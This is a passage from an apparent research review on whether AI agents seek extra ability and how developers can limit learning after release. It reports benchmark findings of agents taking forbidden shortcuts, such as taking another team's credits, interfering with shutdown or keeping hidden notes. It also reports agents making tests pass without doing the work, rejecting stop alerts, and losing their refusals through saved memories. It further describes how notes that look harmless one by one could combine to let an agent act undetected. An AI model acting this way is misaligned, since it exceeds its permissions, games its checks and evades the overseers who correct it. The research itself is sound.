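| 10% | 1,000 | 230 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 461 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 691 |

The researchers call the saving exponential because each time the learner cuts its error rate to a tenth, the usual method needs ten times as many demonstrations, while the new method needs only a fixed number more. The true numbers could be much larger than those in the table, because the constants may be large.

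The method reduces only the number of demonstrations needed. The learner still has to try about $d/\varepsilon$ problems to find the ones it gets wrong, so the method helps most when demonstrations are hard to get and answers are easy to check.

The proof also assumes that the checker is always right and that at least one of the models available to the learner would answer every problem correctly. The main result further assumes that each problem has only one correct answer and that a model always gives the same response to the same problem, though language models usually vary their responses. Rajaraman and colleagues extend the analysis to such models. They don't need to assume anything about how hard the problems are or how common each kind is.

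They prove a second result for reinforcement learning, where the learner has no teacher. Let $C$ measure how rarely the original model produces correct reasoning. The number of attempts grows with $dC/\varepsilon$ without choosing, and with $dC + d/\varepsilon$ with choosing. If $C$ is 1,000 and the target error rate $\varepsilon$ is 1%, choosing reduces the number of attempts from 100,000$d$ to 1,100$d$, again ignoring constants and smaller factors.

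The theory implies that choosing which problems to work on becomes more valuable as an agent improves. A beginner learns something from almost any problem, but an expert has to search for problems it still gets wrong. A coding agent that already fixes nearly every bug in a program would therefore gain more from picking its next bug carefully than a weaker agent would.

The learner in these proofs chooses from problems that someone else supplies. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) considers a learner that makes its own problems. It splits a long problem into shorter ones, learns to solve those, and combines what it has learned to solve the original.

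### What agents gain from experience

Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, measured how efficiently current models turn experience into better performance. They use "plasticity" to mean improvement per dollar spent on learning, a different sense from the one in the discussion of empowerment.

Every model played chess, and some also played Go on a five-by-five board and Hex, a game about connecting two sides of a board. Each model's weights stayed frozen, and it started every game with an empty context. Between rounds, it studied its training games and revised a lasting collection of tools, strategies and notes. In the main chess test, each of 20 rounds included 16 training games. The model also played 24 games that it couldn't learn from, 12 against opponents of the same strength and 12 against stronger ones.

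To calculate plasticity, they fitted a curve to the model's scores and found the point where the model had made 90% of its total improvement. They then divided the improvement up to that point by the cost of the learning. The table shows the percentage of possible points that three models scored against chess opponents of the same strength, and their plasticity across all three games.

| | Chess score before learning | Average chess score, last five tests | Points gained per $1,000 |
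|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 66.4 | 233 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Near 0 | 36.9 | 298 |

The best player was therefore not the most efficient learner. Several other models hardly improved, and a few got worse. Models generally improved less against stronger opponents, but GPT-5.6 Sol improved more against them in Hex, from 28.1% to 78.1%.

Efficiency also depended on the game. In NetHack, a long and difficult adventure game, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds. Claude Opus 5.5, the only one of six models with a reliable improvement, went from about 2,000 to 6,000. One mistake could also undo earlier progress. Claude Opus 5 had become much better at Go until an error in a tool it made in the last round sharply lowered its score.

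In the learning failures the researchers examined, models with low plasticity had often saved something relevant but not used it. The more efficient learners usually used what they had saved but sometimes still made the mistake it was meant to prevent.

This is good evidence that some models can improve considerably through their own notes and tools. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from playing, because the models also used a lot of computation to analyse games and write tools. The researchers set the games, the opponents and the times for revision, so the models could not choose what to practise.

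Other methods have given weaker results. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) retested two methods that save lessons from completed tasks. Agent Workflow Memory stores step-by-step procedures from successful attempts, while ReasoningBank stores more general advice from successes and failures. They tested GPT-5-mini on three collections of web-browsing tasks and ran each experiment three times.

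On the WebArena benchmark, the agent succeeded on 54.8% of tasks without memory, 54.1% with Agent Workflow Memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank. The improvement with ReasoningBank wasn't statistically significant, so neither memory method showed clear evidence of learning. Memory also made results less consistent in 17 of 24 comparisons. In one group of tasks, the best and worst runs with ReasoningBank were 10 percentage points apart. A chance event early in a run can affect what the agent writes down, which then affects what it does later.

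The order of the tasks mattered more than either method. WebArena's default order runs from easy to hard. Without memory, the agent succeeded on around 75% of the first tasks but fewer than 40% of those after the first 150. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank's average gain of 1.5 percentage points became a loss of 4.5 points.

Ye and colleagues read the agent's notes to find out why. Many contained advice to send commands directly to a website's software, which the agent couldn't do because it could only use a browser. The part of the system that wrote the notes lacked this information. Giving it clearer information about the environment, along with feedback and marking criteria, recovered 31% of the lost performance.

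The six-point difference between the default and shuffled orders suggests that an agent could benefit from choosing its own order. An agent with twenty bugs to fix could start with the easy ones and save lessons that help with the rest. But Ye and colleagues didn't let the agent choose. A good order for learning also may not suit users waiting for urgent work.

These results are much less encouraging than those of Mirtaheri and colleagues. Their tasks shared much more hidden structure, so a lesson from one task was more likely to apply to the next.

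### Capabilities nobody asked for

With most coding agents, a person still has to decide which lessons are worth keeping. For example, Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026, *Phronix*) had Claude Code, running GPT-5.5, add performance monitoring to a program for genetics research. It succeeded after 50 tool calls and discovered along the way that the installation needed an extra setting. It saved none of this, so it would have had to work everything out again the next time.

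Phronix is an addition to an agent's scaffold that records everything the agent does and turns it into reusable capabilities. It makes tools from steps that are the same every time, and written instructions from steps that need judgment, such as deciding which parts of a program to monitor. Before storing a new tool, Phronix checks that it runs and doesn't duplicate an existing one.

Phronix created between 7.6 and 30.8 capabilities per task without instruction from the user. Once it had the capabilities a task needed, it created fewer than two. When a task came up again, agents solved it at the first attempt 93 to 95% of the time, using about a quarter to a third as many tokens as a single attempt without Phronix. On the genetics program, the agent passed all 11 correctness checks, compared with six without Phronix.

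Devarajan and colleagues also report that Phronix raised the share of SWE-Bench tasks that two cheaper models solved, from 29% to 91% for one and from 27% to 87% for the other. These results don't show how much the stored capabilities helped, because Phronix also researches failed tasks and gives the agent more attempts as long as its results keep improving.

The agent built up thirty capabilities during a job nobody described as practice because its designers wrote a program that saves capabilities whatever the model would have done. "Without user instruction" means only that the user didn't ask for this, so the growth doesn't show that the agent wants to become more capable. In the example without Phronix, the model had the same opportunity to learn from its work and saved no capabilities.

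### Practising before the work begins

*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent practise in unfamiliar software before it attempts a task there. One language model, the curriculum agent, sets exercises. A second, the actor, attempts them and keeps notes, and a third, the verifier, checks the results without seeing the actor's reasoning or memory.

Practice has two stages. The curriculum agent first assigns about eight varied exercises, up to four at a time, to give the actor a general understanding of the software. It then assigns harder exercises one at a time, aimed at gaps in the actor's knowledge, until it decides that further practice isn't worthwhile. The actor then starts the real task, and its notes no longer change.

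The researchers tested the system on two sets of computer tasks, OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam. For each set, the first column gives the average score with partial credit, and the second gives the number of tasks fully completed.

| | OSWorld, average score | OSWorld, tasks completed | Last Exam, average score | Last Exam, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without practice | 71.97% | 31 of 82 | 83.75% | 33 of 67 |
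| With practice | 78.98% | 35 of 82 | 84.82% | 34 of 67 |

Practice helped noticeably on OSWorld but made little difference on Agents' Last Exam. On four OSWorld tasks, the researchers also tested each stage of practice separately. The average score was 74.54% with both stages, 65.52% with only the varied exercises and 56.50% with only the hard ones. On two of the four tasks, the agent did worse after practising only hard exercises than with no practice. So an agent that starts with the hardest exercises can learn less than one that starts with varied ones, though four tasks are too few to tell how often this happens.

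The curriculum agent has access to the real task while it chooses exercises, so this is closer to preparing for a known task than to learning for unknown future ones. Still, the system shows that a language model can identify the skills it needs for a particular task, and it lets the model partly control how long it prepares.

### When practice is worth more than work

Suppose an agent can either start its assigned tasks or practise first. Practice costs $K$ dollars, including the cost of delaying the work. It raises the agent's success rate on later tasks by $\Delta_{\text{practice}}$, but the agent would also have learned something by simply working, which would have raised the rate by $\Delta_{\text{work}}$. If each success is worth $V$ dollars and $N$ tasks follow, practice is the better choice when

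$$N\,(\Delta_{\text{practice}} - \Delta_{\text{work}})\,V > K.$$

For example, practice might cost $60 and raise the success rate by 7 percentage points, while ordinary work would raise it by 3 points. If each success is worth $10, the extra 4 points add an average of 40 cents to the value of each later task, so practice pays for itself only after 150 tasks. A hundred copies that share a memory would reach that total within two tasks each.

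Practice is most useful when the work ahead is unfamiliar but repetitive, as in Voyager's new world or a company's own software. In that case, doing ordinary work instead is better only if the agent is already good at it or would learn nearly as much from it as from practice. The agent also needs a reliable way to check its results. In Absolute Zero, a computer can check the exercises by running them, and Voyager made less than half as many discoveries without its self-check. If the agent learns the wrong lessons, as it did with the shuffled web tasks, practice can make it worse, and doing more tasks afterward won't make up for that.

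Mistakes also did little harm in all of these experiments. An agent that practised on a live customer database could do damage that far outweighed the value of anything it learned.

The systems leave different decisions to the agent:

| | Who sets the aim | Who chooses what to practise | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | The designers, in the prompt | The model | Every program that passes its self-check |
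| Absolute Zero | The designers, through the reward | The model | Changes to its weights |
| HERAKLES | The designers, in a list of goals | The training system, though the model chooses the steps | Skills compiled into a network |
| *Agent Plasticity* | The researchers | The researchers | Tools and notes that the model chooses to write |
| Phronix | The user | Nobody, as the agent learns from assigned work | Capabilities that the scaffold saves |
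| RSIAgent | The user, through the task | The model, which also decides when to stop | Notes that the model writes |

In three of the six, a model chooses or writes its own practice tasks, generally well enough to improve. Language models can therefore recognise instructive experience and use it, at least when someone asks them to. But in every case the designers decided that the agent would practise or that it would save what it learned. None of these agents had to choose between finishing an assigned task and learning something for later.

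## Whether current agents seek ability without being told to

To find out whether agents would seek experience on their own, researchers have to look at what models do when nobody has asked them to improve. The first attempts used questionnaires.

### Asking models what they want

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write large sets of questions about the personalities and wishes that AI systems express. A typical question asks the model whether it would make a given statement. Some sets cover a desire for cognitive enhancement, resources or more options.

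Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, used these questions to compare assistants with different training. Assistants trained to follow the general principle of doing what is best for humanity expressed much less interest in power, wealth and survival than the others. But they also answered "no" to almost everything, including whether they would say that their country should welcome immigrants, because they had learned not to express preferences. The researchers concluded that yes-or-no questions weren't very useful for assistants like these.

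Answers also changed during training. Before training, one model's answer favored immortality over limitless power, partly because immortality would give it time to acquire knowledge. After 250 steps, its answer was that it had no desires or goals of its own. The training may have removed a desire or only taught the model not to express one. Kundu and colleagues don't assume that a model's statements about its desires reflect real desires.

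In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) checked whether models can predict their own behaviour, using nine behavioural tests on topics such as flattery, cheating and breaking company policy. In one, a model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each of many school subjects. The average correlation between predictions and behaviour across all the tests was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but their predictions about capable AI agents in general matched their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

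None of the nine tests was about learning. But if a model can't predict when it will give in to pressure, its claims that it wants or doesn't want more intelligence are probably weak evidence of whether it would go out of its way to learn.

### Useful shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, observed how agents behaved instead of asking them how they would behave. They gave ten models seven computer tasks of the kind a remote worker might do. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, which was usually useful and usually against the rules. The instructions didn't mention the shortcut, but the agent could find it among the files and tools.

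Each model did eight versions of every task, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the files and services to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut. After two corrections by hand, the number of runs in which it had was 86, or 5.1%.

| Task | Shortcut | Cases in 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a cloud service within budget | Take another team's credits without approval | 37 |
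| Release software in stages | Override a maintenance stop | 19 |
| Finish an analysis before a machine closes | Interfere with the shutdown or the submission | 17 |
| Save the results of a training run | Interfere with cost or shutdown controls | 6 |
| Submit a computing job by a deadline | Use someone else's higher-priority account | 4 |
| Answer support tickets | Keep hidden notes for later sessions | 2 |
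| Complete a financial audit | Draw on a restricted reserve | 1 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, with a rate of about 17% each. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none, and the other six models had rates between 1% and 7%. All ten are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

The eight versions show what made agents more likely to take a shortcut:

| Version | Cases in 210 runs |
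|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut useful but forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, with a vague rule instead of a clear one | 14 |
| Same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Same, with critical stakes and nothing carried over afterwards | 3 |
| Shortcut useful and permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut useful but forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

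When the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless lowered the rate from 8.1% to 0.5%. Permission was the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that agents were responding to the shortcut's usefulness. Blocking the approved route raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%, but this comparison is harder to interpret because an agent also had to be able to carry out the shortcut. In one blocked run, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still 500 credits short and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took the credits and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later.

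The researchers used other language models to help review all 86 cases. They found that 83 were shortcuts aimed at completing the task, and in 74 of these the agent had tried the approved route first. They found no sign of coherent planning against the user.

These agents therefore acted on an existing incentive at least some of the time. But the shortcut's benefit came within the same task, so even an agent with a discount factor of 0 would have reason to take it.

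### Hidden notes for the next day

The support task comes closest to testing whether an agent tries to retain experience. The agent resolves customers' tickets and can pass information to the next day's shift through an approved queue. The shortcut is to keep hidden notes of its own. Agents took this shortcut in 2 of 240 runs (0.8%), according to the *Instrumental Choices* project page.

One of these cases is a doubtful example of keeping experience. In that run, the approved route was blocked and the automatic check wasn't valid, so the researchers classified the case by hand. The agent had interfered with the support system to get the approved handoff to work. Without this case, the rate is 0.4%.

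Hidden notes had little extra value because the approved queue already let agents pass on what the next shift needed. The notes were also forbidden in most versions, and an agent might want to keep a lesson without wanting it enough to break a rule. The result therefore doesn't show that agents have no interest in remembering what they learn. A more informative test would allow notes but make the agent spend time on them that it could have spent on tickets.

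The version in which nothing carried over provides little evidence, even though it removes the reason to save anything for later. It had only three cases across all seven tasks, compared with four in the version with critical stakes alone, and most of the tasks had nothing to do with memory.

### Ten jobs in a row

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) used a longer series of tasks. Each agent administered a Linux computer and had up to 25 turns for each of ten tasks. It could see the names of all ten from the start and received test results as it went. The tasks took place in a single conversation, so what the agent learned from one stayed in its context for the next.

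The researchers looked for power-seeking, which they define as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. Their examples include collecting unnecessary data and storing tools for use in later tasks. They tested seven models under four conditions, with or without a threat to shut the agent down if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and with or without a warning that someone would review its work for shortcuts. They did ten runs in each condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

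A language model judged the records and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these. The corrected estimates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five models between 0.28% and 1.54%. The threat of shutdown didn't increase the overall rate. The category that includes unnecessary data collection averaged 0.87% before correction, but it also covers other kinds of resources, so this figure overstates how often agents collected unnecessary data.

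The researchers also ran a positive control, a test in which the behaviour is expected to appear. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges, expand its work beyond its assigned tasks and keep going when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, which shows that it could detect obvious power-seeking, but an agent quietly saving a useful script would be harder to spot.

The corrected estimates also assume that the judge missed no power-seeking in the 2,749 tasks it didn't flag. The reviewers first checked 51 of these and agreed with the judge on all of them. Based on that check alone, the judge could have missed power-seeking in up to about 6% of unflagged tasks. The reviewers then checked more and found no misses, which makes such a high rate less likely, but the true rates of power-seeking could still be somewhat higher than the estimates.

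Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both took on extra work, and neither gave learning as its reason, though the work could look like an attempt to gain experience. Gemini often finished a task and started the next one before receiving the instructions, guessing what to do from the task's name. Azarm and colleagues attribute this to hallucination, since the model treated the list of upcoming tasks as permission to begin them. Claude sometimes went back to tasks it had failed, and wrote that it was trying to get its pass rate above 70%. It did this much more often when the researchers had threatened to shut it down.

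GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini sometimes made a test pass without doing the work it was meant to check. This improved their scores but taught them little about the task. An agent trying mainly to improve its future ability would have less reason to do this, so these cases suggest that the current score influenced these models more than future ability did.

### Agents with nothing assigned

A test with an assigned task can miss an interest in learning that shows up only when an agent has time to spare. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes agents with a lasting memory that ran for long periods with only the instruction "do what you want". Some agents built projects, some investigated their own workings, and some wrote philosophy. Which of these an agent did depended on its model and was stable from run to run.

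An agent may learn something by studying itself or building a project. But these agents gave up no other work to do so, and nobody measured whether it made them better at later tasks. The experiment shows that models have different habits when left alone, but it can't show whether any of them chose an activity in order to learn from it.

### Other reasons for the same behaviour

An agent that does something that would increase its abilities may have misunderstood its task. In earlier studies, models often sabotaged their own shutdown during simple mathematics tasks, but a later analysis found that unclear instructions could explain much of this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, who mention the earlier studies, found a similar effect in their own results, where a vague rule raised the number of cases from 4 to 14.

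A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most cases. With the approved route blocked, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder to report problems instead of breaking policy, a clearer statement of the rule, and an approved way to report that the task couldn't be completed. Many of these agents evidently didn't need the shortcut once it was clear what else would be acceptable.

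Unclear authority affected *SysAdmin* too. Partway through some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert telling the agent to stop work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%. Both models said they doubted that the alert was genuine, so the refusals aren't clear evidence that the agents were protecting their goals. Claude doubted it because it came from the user instead of the system, but the researchers had no way to send Claude a system message during a conversation. They recorded these refusals separately from power-seeking.

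The model may also be role-playing. If a prompt reads like the start of a story about an ambitious AI, a model may continue the story. *Instrumental Choices* used ordinary office tasks to reduce this problem. It cites Hopman and colleagues, who found that scheming was rare in realistic settings but that short additions to the prompt encouraging agency could have a large effect.

Models may also imitate ambition without a prompt that suggests it. Their training text includes many people who want to get better at their jobs, as well as fictional machines that want power. Anthropic's *persona selection model* explains some of a model's behaviour by the character that its training suggests. Anthropic gives the example of a model that learned to cheat during training and then expressed a desire for world domination. When the developers explicitly asked for the cheating, the model no longer expressed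 this desire, because cheating no longer implied a malicious character. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. On this account, a model could say it wants more intelligence without having worked out that intelligence would be useful.

A model that imitates a conscientious new employee might study an unfamiliar program before starting work, and it would learn just as much as a model that had calculated the benefit. The habit might persist after learning stopped being useful. But a very good imitator would stop when a sensible employee would, such as on the last day of a job, and it would then be hard to distinguish from an agent that valued learning as a means to an end.

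Finally, an agent may behave differently because it suspects a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the models' replies and readable reasoning summaries, and found 11 runs in which a model clearly recognised that it might be in an evaluation. The agent took the shortcut in only one of these. Nobody knows how many others had the same suspicion without writing it down. Such suspicion could have lowered the rates in both benchmarks, because the behaviour they tested for is easy to recognise as misconduct. An agent choosing between two legitimate bugs would have less to hide, although it might try to guess which choice the tester wanted.

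### How to test for it directly

Both benchmarks mainly counted actions that broke a rule or went beyond the assigned work, so they will not detect an agent that prefers instructive work but stays within its instructions. Neither benchmark offered agents two tasks that differed only in how much the agent could learn, and the agents that were given no task didn't face that choice either.

A direct test could give an agent a series of bugs to fix in one program and let it choose which of two to fix first. Both are equally urgent and would take about as long, and the agent is equally likely to succeed at either. Both are in code the agent has never seen, so a general liking for novelty wouldn't favour either. But most of the later bugs are in the same part of the program as one of the two, and none are near the other. The agent can see the list of later bugs, and its instructions don't mention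 learning.

The tester would have to make sure that only the agent's knowledge carries over. Otherwise, an agent might choose the first bug in order to tidy code it will need later. To prevent this, the tester can replace the agent's work with a standard fix after each bug and give the bug the agent didn't choose to someone else. The tester could also randomly vary which part of the program the later bugs come from, in case one of the two bugs is more attractive for some other reason.

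Before interpreting an agent's choices, the tester needs to check whether fixing the instructive bug helps with later work. One way is to assign the two bugs at random to other copies of the agent and compare how well they do afterwards. If the copies that fixed the instructive bug do no better, the agent had nothing to gain by choosing it. As a positive control, the tester also needs to check that the agent can pick the instructive bug when told to prepare for later work. If it can't, its choices without that instruction are weak evidence of what it wants.

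The main comparison is between two versions of the test. In one, the agent knows it will keep its memory for the rest of the series. In the other, it knows the tester will erase its memory after the first bug.

| What influences the choice | Memory kept | Memory erased |
|---|---|---|
| Learning as a means to later success | Prefers the instructive bug | No preference |
| A fixed habit of choosing work related to later tasks | Prefers the instructive bug | Prefers the instructive bug |
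| A liking for anything new, or no interest in learning | No preference | No preference |

The two versions will produce the same behaviour unless the agent believes what it reads about its memory. A preference that remains after erasure could also have a simpler cause. The agent may think a part of the program with many bugs is more important, even though the instructions describe the two bugs as equally urgent.

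The test would need many runs. Suppose agents choose the instructive bug 60% of the time when they keep their memory and 50% when they don't. The tester would need about 390 independent choices in each version for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. *Instrumental Choices* had 210 runs in each version, spread over seven tasks and ten models.

If a preference did appear, researchers could measure its strength by making the instructive bug take longer to fix. Suppose that fixing it saves three minutes on each of five later bugs, or 15 minutes in total. An agent that only wants to finish the whole series quickly should accept up to 15 extra minutes. If an agent accepts no more than five, it either values time saved later at about a third of time spent now or underestimates how much the lesson will help. If it still chooses the instructive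 bug at 20 extra minutes, it either overestimates the benefit or values learning for its own sake.

The same test could show whether training is responsible. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same series of tasks, rewarding one only for the current task and the other for the whole series. If only the second copy came to prefer the instructive bug, that would show that rewarding it for the whole series had caused the preference.

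## Limiting what an agent can learn and what it gains by choosing

Developers have reason to limit learning after release even if no agent seeks it out, because an agent can lose safe behaviour while it gets better at its job. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution, which means self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They looked for it in agents' weights, memory, tools and workflows (the steps the scaffold follows for each job).

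### Safe behaviour lost through learning

To study changes to weights, the researchers tested models trained on tasks the models had generated themselves, including the Absolute Zero models. Every model became less safe. When the researchers repeated the Absolute Zero training for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell gradually. Safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. One likely reason for the decline is that a model's safety training and skills are stored in the same weights, so new learning can overwrite both, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*.

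An agent can also lose safe behaviour while its weights stay frozen. SE-Agent, a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on ordinary software bugs for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 54.4% of them, down from 99.4% before it had any memory. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and in the remaining quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material instead of rules raised refusals only to 66.9%. The experiment compared an agent that had saved strategies in its context with one that had none, so it is unclear whether the lessons themselves weakened the refusals or whether any long text about getting coding work done would have had the same effect.

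Sometimes an agent learns a bad lesson. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved consistently for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It came to associate refunds with high ratings, and by round 60 its behaviour had suddenly become much less safe.

For tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, and the second task in each pair involved a security risk. For example, an agent might write a tool for unpacking archive files and then use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. For workflows, an automatic optimiser spent 20 rounds improving how an agent wrote code. The best workflow generated three answers and combined them into one. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step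 favoured detailed answers, including malicious ones.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar memory test on 11 newer models. Each model received a record of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request for which the previously successful approach would be wrong. In a medical case from the earlier study, the agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The table shows the range of unsafe responses for ten of the models, with ten cases in each area.

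| | No memory | With memory | With memory and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40–80% | 70–100% | 0–100% |
| Customer service | 0–10% | 90–100% | 70–100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 50–100% | 30–80% |
| Finance | 0–10% | 0–60% | 0–60% |

The eleventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses under any condition, so a misleading memory doesn't affect every model. The test can't show how often agents would build up such memories in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the records to contain a tempting shortcut.

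In the tool tests, the same 11 models reused their own tools unsafely in 24–56% of cases. They also accepted 82–95% of software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. A reminder to check for danger lowered the acceptance rate from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro but only from 88% to 87% for Kimi K2.

Learning from others can sometimes make agents safer. Liu and colleagues let agents use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that lets them rewrite the file containing their core instructions. The researchers gave four models the instructions that one agent had rewritten for itself, and tested them with 30 web pages containing hidden commands. All four resisted the commands better than before, and the weakest model obeyed them on 10 pages instead of 16. This is probably because Moltbook happened to contain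 a lot of discussion about security. The agents might have learned something worse on another site.

None of these experiments shows that an agent wants to learn. The agents learned from tasks or records that the researchers supplied, or from exercises that training had rewarded them for writing. They became less safe as a side effect of this learning. But an agent that sought extra experience could accumulate such side effects faster, and its developers would have less control over which ones occurred.

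### Where a limit can act

Experience affects an agent's later behaviour only after several steps, and a developer can limit each one. These limits differ in how they affect the agent's incentive to choose instructive work.

| What the developer controls | Possible limit | Effect on the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the task | People or a random draw assign the work | Remains, but the agent has fewer ways to act on it |
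| What the system records | It saves nothing, or only certain kinds of information | Disappears for lessons that nothing else preserves |
| What the system filters out | It deletes unwanted material before the agent can learn from it | Disappears for lessons that the filter reliably catches |
| Where lessons go | Into text instead of weights | Remains, but people can check the lessons more easily |
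| How far and how long changes last | A cap on changes, or regular resets | Becomes weaker, and can disappear |
| When an update takes effect | Only after it passes a test | Remains for lessons that pass |
| Which results earn credit | Only those of the current task | Remains, but training hides it |

An agent that has acquired a habit of choosing instructive work may keep choosing it even when the incentive has been removed, as in the version of the two-bug test where the tester erases the agent's memory.

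### Assigning tasks and erasing records

Assigning tasks is simple, and many products already do it because users decide what the agent works on. But the agent can still choose how to do its task. If it can't pick a bug it would learn from, it can spend an extra hour reading unfamiliar code while fixing the bug it was assigned. A developer could limit this with a time budget, although careful work sometimes needs the extra hour.

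Regular resets can remove the agent's incentive to choose novel tasks. In the earlier example, the agent gives up 4 points by taking a novel task, then earns 1 extra point on each later task. If the developer clears the agent's memory after every five tasks, at most four later tasks can benefit from the lesson, so the agent gains no more than it gave up and has no reason to prefer the novel task. With a reset after every 20 tasks, the agent would gain a net 15 points by taking the novel task first. The reset must cover every update channel, because a lesson deleted from the agent's notes may survive in a tool it built.

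A developer can also choose what the system records. The customer-service agent might have learned a better lesson if its records had included both the customer's rating and whether each refund followed company policy. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping only essential data, logging every change an agent makes to itself, and requiring human review before an agent changes its basic goals or safety rules. An agent's instructions also affect what it saves. In the Moltbook experiment, agents that started with strict security instructions mostly left their core instructions unchanged, while some with looser instructions rewrote theirs extensively.

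### Filtering lessons that are harmless one by one

A filter on experience can check either what the agent sees or what it is about to save. The second check is easier when the agent saves lessons in plain language, because the filter can read exactly what will persist.

Even a good filter may not remove enough bad experience. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on ordinary instructions mixed with different amounts of bad medical advice, then tested their honesty on other subjects. With only 1% bad examples, dishonesty rose by roughly 30 percentage points in one model and 24 in another. The effect was larger with more bad examples, so cleaner data did help. But if half of an agent's experience were bad, a filter would have to catch 99% of the bad half to bring the bad share down to 1%.

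A harder problem arises when items are harmful only in combination. Suppose a coding agent saves three notes over several months: where a company stores the password for its live servers, which command skips the usual review, and when the monitoring program restarts each night. Each note could help with legitimate maintenance, but together they would let the agent change the live system without anyone noticing. A filter that checks one note at a time would have no basis for rejecting any of them. Someone could also teach the agent something forbidden by feeding it the material in small pieces.

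A filter could compare each new note with those already in memory, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A thousand notes form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Having a language model read the entire collection and look for dangerous combinations is more practical than checking every group separately. The model would still have to recognise what a combination makes possible, and it may miss something the agent could do with its notes.

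When an agent's lessons are stored in its weights, a filter can't read them, only the training data. The Absolute Zero result suggests that filtering this data may not be enough, because the models became less safe even though there was no explicitly harmful material to remove.

Such filters are therefore unlikely to catch new capabilities reliably by themselves. A developer can also test the agent before and after each update, for example by checking whether it can now change a copy of the live system without being detected. This measures the combined effect of everything the agent has learned, but it can find only capabilities that somebody thought to test for.

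### Updates that people can read, limit and undo

Lessons stored as text are easier to remove than lessons stored in weights. If an agent has a note to grant every refund, someone can delete that line and leave the rest. Undoing the same lesson in the weights usually means returning to an earlier version and losing everything learned since. But text is easy to check only if people know where to look. The OpenClaw agents kept information in several places, including their context, new text files, logs, program code, and files describing their skills and core instructions. Liu and colleagues warn that this makes the agents' memory much harder to monitor.

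Developers can also limit how far an update changes the weights. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a common approach, which trains a model to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{old}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{change}}.$$

The first term measures errors on new tasks, the second measures the loss of old abilities, and the third penalises unwanted changes to the weights. The two $\lambda$ values set how much the last two terms count. If the old abilities include refusing harmful requests, the second term can help preserve those refusals. Larger $\lambda$ values keep the agent closer to the version its developers tested but make new lessons harder to learn. This weakens the agent's incentive to seek such lessons but may not remove it.

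Rolling an agent back to an earlier version is a useful safeguard if the developer notices the problem. It can't reverse what the agent has already done, such as paying out refunds. The developer must also clear any notes that other copies have taken from the faulty version. And the earlier version may no longer work well if its surroundings have changed since.

The possibility of rollback also makes lessons slightly less valuable to the agent, as does any other risk of losing them.

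### Testing an update before release

A gated update takes effect only after it has passed a check. *Physical AI* sets out a loop of this kind for robots:

1. The robot logs its attempts, including the model version, the instruction, the outcome and any point at which a person took over.
2. The developers look for gaps in its abilities, such as a gripper that keeps losing hold of objects.
3. They collect data aimed at those gaps.
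4. They train a new version offline, so the working robot's model doesn't change during training.
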